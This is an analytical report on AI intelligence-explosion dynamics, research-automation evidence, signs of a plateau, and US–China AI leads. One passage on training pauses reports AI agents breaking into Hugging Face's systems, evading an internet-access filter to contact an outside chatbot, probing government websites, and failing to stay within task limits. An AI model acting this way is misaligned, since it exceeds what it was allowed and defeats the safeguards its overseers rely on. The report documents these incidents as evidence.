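In the right-hand column, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the software would become infinitely good after about 23 months. This is impossible, so the model must break down before then, but until it does, it describes an intelligence explosion. An l above 1 is hard to achieve because extra researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Better software would have to make the AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous.

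The left-hand column shows diminishing returns without a plateau. A doubles ten times in seven and a half years, growing about 1,000-fold, and in the long run it still grows tenfold whenever the elapsed time doubles. A patient state might reach its technical target this way, although its lead might not last that long.

The current speed of progress does not show which column applies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and derives a "reproduction number" that exceeds 1 when improvements amplify each other. AI could improve rapidly while this number is below 1, for instance because developers were adding people and chips. The number could also rise above 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration.

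### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually summarise the model by the ratio r = l/b, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, under the conventional model, returns look strong enough for an explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts with such a historical estimate and adjusts it for a future in which AI does the research and compute stays fixed.

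| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates, at least initially, at about 60 per cent. The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The same calculation gives about 0.6 without the second step, which rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and about 2.1 without the fifth. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing estimates rest on weak data and misspecified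 models, and that targeted experiments would settle more than further analysis of old trends.

Progress could still be very fast for a while if r were close to 1. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour increases 900-fold, but in their central estimate software progress becomes only eight times as fast (range 2 to 32). They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. In a typical case, most of the compression comes from the initial jump. Progress then accelerates gently with their central values, which include an l of about 0.3, as each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before.

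They also assume that software has a ceiling, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. They estimate that a human brain learns with about 10^24 operations in a lifetime, while training an AI researcher takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. They then guess how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be, and conclude that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten in total. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls, and in the median case progress starts to slow after a few factors of ten. Even an intelligence explosion would end in diminishing returns, and whether the state achieved its aim would depend on how capable the AI was by then.

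### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing uses chips. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may end up waiting for results. Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion depends on it:

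- If the elasticity is above 1, better thinking can replace experiments, and an explosion needs l > b, as before.
- If it equals 1, only the share of research effort that comes from labour counts, so l is smaller.
- If it is below 1, compute sets a limit on research effort and l eventually falls to zero. An explosion then requires b < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With b = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

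Davidson and Houlden assume the middle case. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, so thinking could largely replace compute. A second calculation counts experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

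The data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, are not enough to tell which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training. A later Epoch estimate for 2024, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, attributes 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio does not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

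The disagreement is partly about which experiments matter. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size, so those who expect an explosion think the bottleneck will ease as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu answer that efficiency also makes the leading models bigger in effective terms, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson and Houlden agree that rising compute has not let developers run more frontier-sized experiments in the past, but they point out that software improved quickly anyway. Their argument is convincing for a research workforce that grows two- or threefold a year, but less so for a 900-fold increase, which is far outside the range of the historical data.

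Interviews offer some further evidence that compute is a mild constraint. AI researchers interviewed by the forecasting project AI 2027 expected to progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. Again, though, compute per researcher changes much more in Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which finds that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-size models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas help only on ever larger computers, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips will run out of useful ideas. But developers may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected their computers to grow, and with fixed chips they would have reason to look for other kinds.

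People can also be a bottleneck if AI cannot do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more work per chip from AI that takes over tasks only people could do before. The tasks depend on each other, so adding AI labour to the automated ones has limited value while people still do the rest. If human work is a tenth of a project and the tasks must be done in sequence, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does its part instantly. The model leaves out the compute bottlenecks, so it covers only one of the ways the feedback could weaken.

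### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close current AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without more people or chips. They multiplied three quantities: how much software improves with more research effort, how much research effort rises with more capable AI, and how much capability rises with better software. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They put the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. The second must then be above 1/6.5, so each extra point on the Epoch index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

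They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent per index point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, a gain spread over 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overrate such gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points.

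The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold figure with this one, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

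An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute that process needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". Some experimental evidence for them comes from METR, which had AI agents search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human researchers continued to find more. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and better models may level off later.

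Two researchers who co-wrote the paper are more open to an explosion than its calculation might suggest. In a note published by METR (2026), they write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If AI progress accelerates, it may not do so in everything a state needs. AI improves most easily at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and these are also useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than in broad ones. A programme could have AI systems that are extraordinarily good at AI research and still make slow progress on weapons that need physical tests, or on judging what a rival government will do.

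Money can also keep progress going if the feedback through software is too weak. AI that raises output pays for more chips and research, which produce better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this financial loop with the technological one. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. A secret national project would have trouble using the financial loop because it would have few products to sell, so its growth would depend on what the legislature appropriated each year.

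## Whether AI progress is slowing, and how a plateau would be recognised

Any of these bottlenecks could cause a plateau, but the aggregate record to autumn 2026 shows none. The broadest index of AI capability has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Sceptics mostly doubt that these gains carry over to real work or that they can last.

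### The capability record

Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025 because models were nearing the top score on individual tests too quickly for any single test to rank them. A model needs results on at least four of more than three dozen tests to get a score. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models. The scores below come from slightly different editions of the index.

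| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, both from September 2024, were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, a rate of about 16 points a year.

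METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software and research. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's was 214 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview's, which METR measured in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. That is at least eight doublings in three years. Estimates of the recent doubling time range from 89 days to 4.5 months. METR (2026) gave the lower figure in January for the period since 2024, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, gives 4 to 4.5 months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

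A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals and an index that rises in a straight line both indicate steady progress, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before testing them for acceleration. The same models can therefore seem to improve explosively on a chart of hours and unremarkably on a chart of index points.

### Why a saturated test can look like a plateau

A test stops measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty of the test, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve on either side:

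score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)/5))

The table shows the scores of a series of models, each exactly 5 index points better than the one before.

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12% | |
| −5 | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 73% | 23 |
| 10 | 88% | 15 |
| 15 | 95% | 7 |
| 20 | 98% | 3 |

The rate of progress is constant in this example, but someone who followed only this test would see progress speed up and then stall. With progress steady at 14 points a year, the test score would climb from 12 to 88 per cent in about 17 months. The bottom of the curve is misleading too, because a model can improve a great deal while its score on a very hard test stays near zero.

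Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch later corrected the problem set. On the corrected version, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Vellum. No later model can beat Astra by more than 2.4 points on this test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is outpacing the tests designed to measure it.

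Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training, rose towards the maximum even faster. The best score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and about 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation puts around every model, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI. An apparent limit of a model can therefore be partly a limit of the software around it.

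METR's time-horizon measurements also have an upper limit. METR wrote in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and it has since called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that staff shortages may delay a measurement or cause it to skip a model. The measured horizons may therefore stop rising because METR lacks hard tasks or staff, even if AI progress has not slowed.

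The Epoch index reduces this problem, because new tests can replace saturated ones, but it is not precise enough to detect a short plateau. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, nearly 3 points, and the frontier gains only 3.5 points in a quarter. A quarter without a record would therefore not show a plateau, and even a year might not be enough. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points out, and no model has led for as long since. Progress sped up shortly after early 2024, when that long lead could have been mistaken for a plateau.

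### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Public tests cover only the models that companies release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far of what happens before release. Between mid-August and late October, METR examined training data, computing records and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times that earlier pace.

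The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on this version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers this figure very uncertain. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

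Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the scores, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its competitors, in which case the frontier as a whole would have accelerated less than Anthropic did. That would also fit Epoch's nearly straight line. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

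Before METR's visit, Anthropic had concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. This weakens Anthropic's conclusion as evidence against a rapid feedback loop, which had looked good because the company could see its own unreleased models. METR also said that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

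Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

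### Reports from the laboratories

Most other evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from the companies themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement,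 the first of its public models to get that rating.

The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate acceleration. Investors reward signs of rapid progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. But a company that admits to crossing one of its own safety thresholds takes on expensive duties, such as better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI.

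Staff surveys are the weakest part of this evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for a previous model a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

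### Evidence of weaker gains

AI models with high scores are not yet dependable enough to work as employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index. This result measures capability at one moment, so it cannot show a slowdown. Repeating the test every year with the same tasks would be one of the better ways to detect a plateau.

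In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models were improving on standard tests. If he is right, models have improved most on tasks that a computer can mark and least on research that needs judgement. METR's finding does not contradict him, because it also covers mostly well-defined tasks.

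OpenAI's latest release could be evidence for or against a slowdown. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, it scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The gain in score is modest, but the lower cost may matter more to a state that wants to run very large numbers of agents. GPT-6 Astra had also improved in both score and speed. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes.

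Revenue measures whether customers find the models useful. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Still, customers' spending did not suggest that the technology had stalled.

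Some critics accept the scores but doubt that the current approach will lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to it, in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Both objections could be correct even if the index keeps rising. If LeCun is right, a state programme built on language models could report higher scores every year without ever getting the AI it needs.

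Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR's reviewers, by contrast, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. Their understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review, and they were not confident in this conclusion.

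### Forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

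In late July 2026, the crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters, around 1,800 and 1,900, so most of the four-year gap probably comes from the definitions. Definitions probably also explain much of the gap between Metaculus and the institute's panel. None of these dates is a forecast of a plateau, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 may believe that progress will stall, or only that the last few occupations will be very hard to automate.

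Other forecasters extrapolate from research automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, AI Futures' scenario of a rapid takeoff. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would put AI that builds its own successors less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hobbs and colleagues do not rule out any of the four trajectories to 2030 in their OECD working paper.

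### Why better data may not settle the matter in advance

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a workshop on the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups, one expecting rapid progress towards very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that would level off much earlier. Both groups accepted that companies were already using AI for research and would use it more.

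Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be able to settle the dispute, because each group starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. Their report divides the work roughly into engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and science, such as choosing what to investigate and making sense of surprising results. If AI took over most of the engineering within two years, both groups would have predicted the same data up to that point. Those who think science is only a harder version of the same work would then expect AI to take it over soon too, while those who think scientific judgement is the real bottleneck would expect the gains to run out.

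METR's findings at Anthropic fit both views. The company's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If it does, the case for an early plateau becomes much weaker. If AI remains an assistant for several more years while the acceleration fades, the last year will look like one of the temporary "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

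Toner and colleagues still want better indicators, since nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. They warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

### Pauses, secrecy and shortages

Progress can also appear to stop without a plateau, because developers have stopped working, are hiding their results or cannot get enough chips.

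OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked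 the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

OpenAI cancelled a model and went eleven weeks without a new flagship, but the gap was poor evidence of a plateau. The company had just released a model with a record score, gave a specific reason for each pause, and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a programme has no such public record, the best test is how fast capability grows once work restarts. After a pause, growth should soon return to its earlier rate, and capability may jump if researchers kept developing ideas in the meantime, whereas a programme on a plateau will go on producing small gains.

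Secrecy produces the opposite error when the best models are hidden, because outsiders then underestimate progress. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and Rodriguez reports that they are better than any the public has seen. The technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. A secret state programme would have no products, so outsiders would have to judge it by its hiring and its purchases of chips and electricity. These signs show only effort, so heavy spending with no visible results could mean either a plateau or a hidden success.

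A shortage of chips slows progress even if nothing has gone wrong with the methods. Models have gained about 15 points on the Epoch index for each tenfold increase in compute, so the index would rise more slowly if the supply of chips levelled off. Analysts can check whether a shortage is the cause by comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. If the newer ones are still clearly better, software is improving and more chips would probably help.

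| | Effort | What outsiders see | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Continues or grows | Flat scores on tests with room to improve | Much larger training runs bring little gain |
| Pause | Stops for a time | No new models | Gains return soon after work restarts |
| Secrecy | Continues | No new models, or weaker ones | Reviewers with access find better models inside |
| Chip shortage | Limited by supply | Slower gains | Newer models do more with the same compute |

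### Observations for and against a plateau

These would count for a plateau:

- For eighteen months or more, no model clearly beats the best score on the Epoch index, although developers keep adding chips and researchers.
- A model trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor gains far less than 15 points.
- Scores on new tests, written to be hard for current models, stay near their starting level for over a year.
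- The cost of reaching a given score stops falling.

These would count against one:

- Models fill up new tests within about a year, as they did with FrontierMath Tier 4.
- Outside reviewers find that unreleased models are well ahead of released ones.
- AI starts to make the main contributions to training new models without human direction.
- Models begin to meet the standard of a competent employee on ordinary work, such as Epoch's own tasks, where no computer can mark the answer.

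## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

To gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, a state must stay ahead of its rivals long enough to use its lead. Leads in most earlier technologies faded as followers copied published ideas, stole secrets and invested heavily once the pioneer had shown what worked. Advocates of a national AI project expect a lead in AI to grow instead, because better AI speeds up the leader's research and earns money for more chips.

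### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, open-weight models from China and elsewhere have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier count by Epoch AI put that gap at three months, or 7 points.

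These figures are approximate. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is about seven months, not four. Developers also release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely equals any earlier leader's. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst has to compare the follower with the next leading model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the leading models, and the choice can change the estimated gap by months.

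Tests of particular skills show similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyber capability. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber capability. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models.

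The American lead may be wider than public models and tests suggest. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before release, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though some of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models badly. By contrast, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of a 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models, but a percentage gap in scores cannot be read as a lag in time, especially when the tests are saturated.

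In late November, the lag showed signs of growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Policy would then have widened the lead, so the increase would not show that AI had begun to widen it by itself.

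### What keeps the followers close

Chinese developers lag the leading American laboratories by only about half as long as the gap in compute would predict. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute and that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. By the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, 16 times the compute is worth about 18 index points, or 15 months at the frontier's recent pace.

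IFP attributes the difference, about six and a half months, to distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its responses (CNAS, 2026). Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller versions, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Anthropic had detected what it judged to be distillation by three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, involving more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) documents that Chinese research papers also describe the practice.

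Some observers give distillation less weight. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that analysts also credit Chinese efficiency. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and also adopt Chinese innovations. It prefers "drafting", a broader term than distillation, taken from cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. A follower can wait until training data become cheap, read about methods that others have shown to work, or steal those methods.

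Knowing that something is possible also helps followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1.

A leader can make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even if a leader hides a model's reasoning, followers can train on the code it writes and the actions it takes. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work by any route, including theft and published methods. Stopping distillation alone would probably leave a smaller gap. Even a lead of 13 to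 14 months is near the bottom of the range of one to three years that Aschenbrenner considers decisive without a fast intelligence explosion.

China could also close the gap by investing more, though AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the gap will stay about the same size. The paper estimates that American sanctions raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent. It also estimates that the United States as a whole has five times as much compute as China, a much smaller advantage than IFP's figure for the leading laboratories. A Chinese state programme that pooled the country's chips might therefore catch up somewhat, unless the United States pooled its chips too.

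China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips and memory are the tighter limit. She also doubts that China is winning back its researchers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

The gap in model quality is small compared with the other gaps. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In February 2026, the research organisation RAND published a model of whether a leader can turn extra income and chips into a growing technical lead.

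### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, after AGI has entered production. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early gains lead to further gains and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn it into military or political dominance.

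The model follows three gaps between the blocs:

- x, the technology gap: how much better the leader's AI is.
- z, the deployment gap: how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- h, the hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

Each gap is a logarithm, so a gap of 0 means parity and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

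dx/dt = −p·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = −q·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = −s·h + μ·y

The rates p, q and s describe how fast each gap would close by itself, through copying, market saturation or the follower's investment. A rate of 0.14 halves a gap in about five years. Sytsma allows p to be negative, in which case the technology gap widens by itself, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

The other letters represent the ways one gap feeds another. Running AI at scale teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI has more uses (ρ). The leader spends part of its extra income, y, on hardware (μ). If its hardware can't run all the AI it wants to use, the shortage limits deployment (τ), and the leader learns only from the AI it can run. When investment responds quickly to productivity, y equals x + z if hardware is ample and x + h if it is scarce.

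### When the lead fades

Suppose hardware is ample and p is positive. A technology gap of x pushes the deployment gap towards ρx/q, the level at which new deployment balances decay. Learning from that deployment adds βρx/q to the technology gap each year, while copying removes px. The lead therefore fades if

p × q > β × ρ

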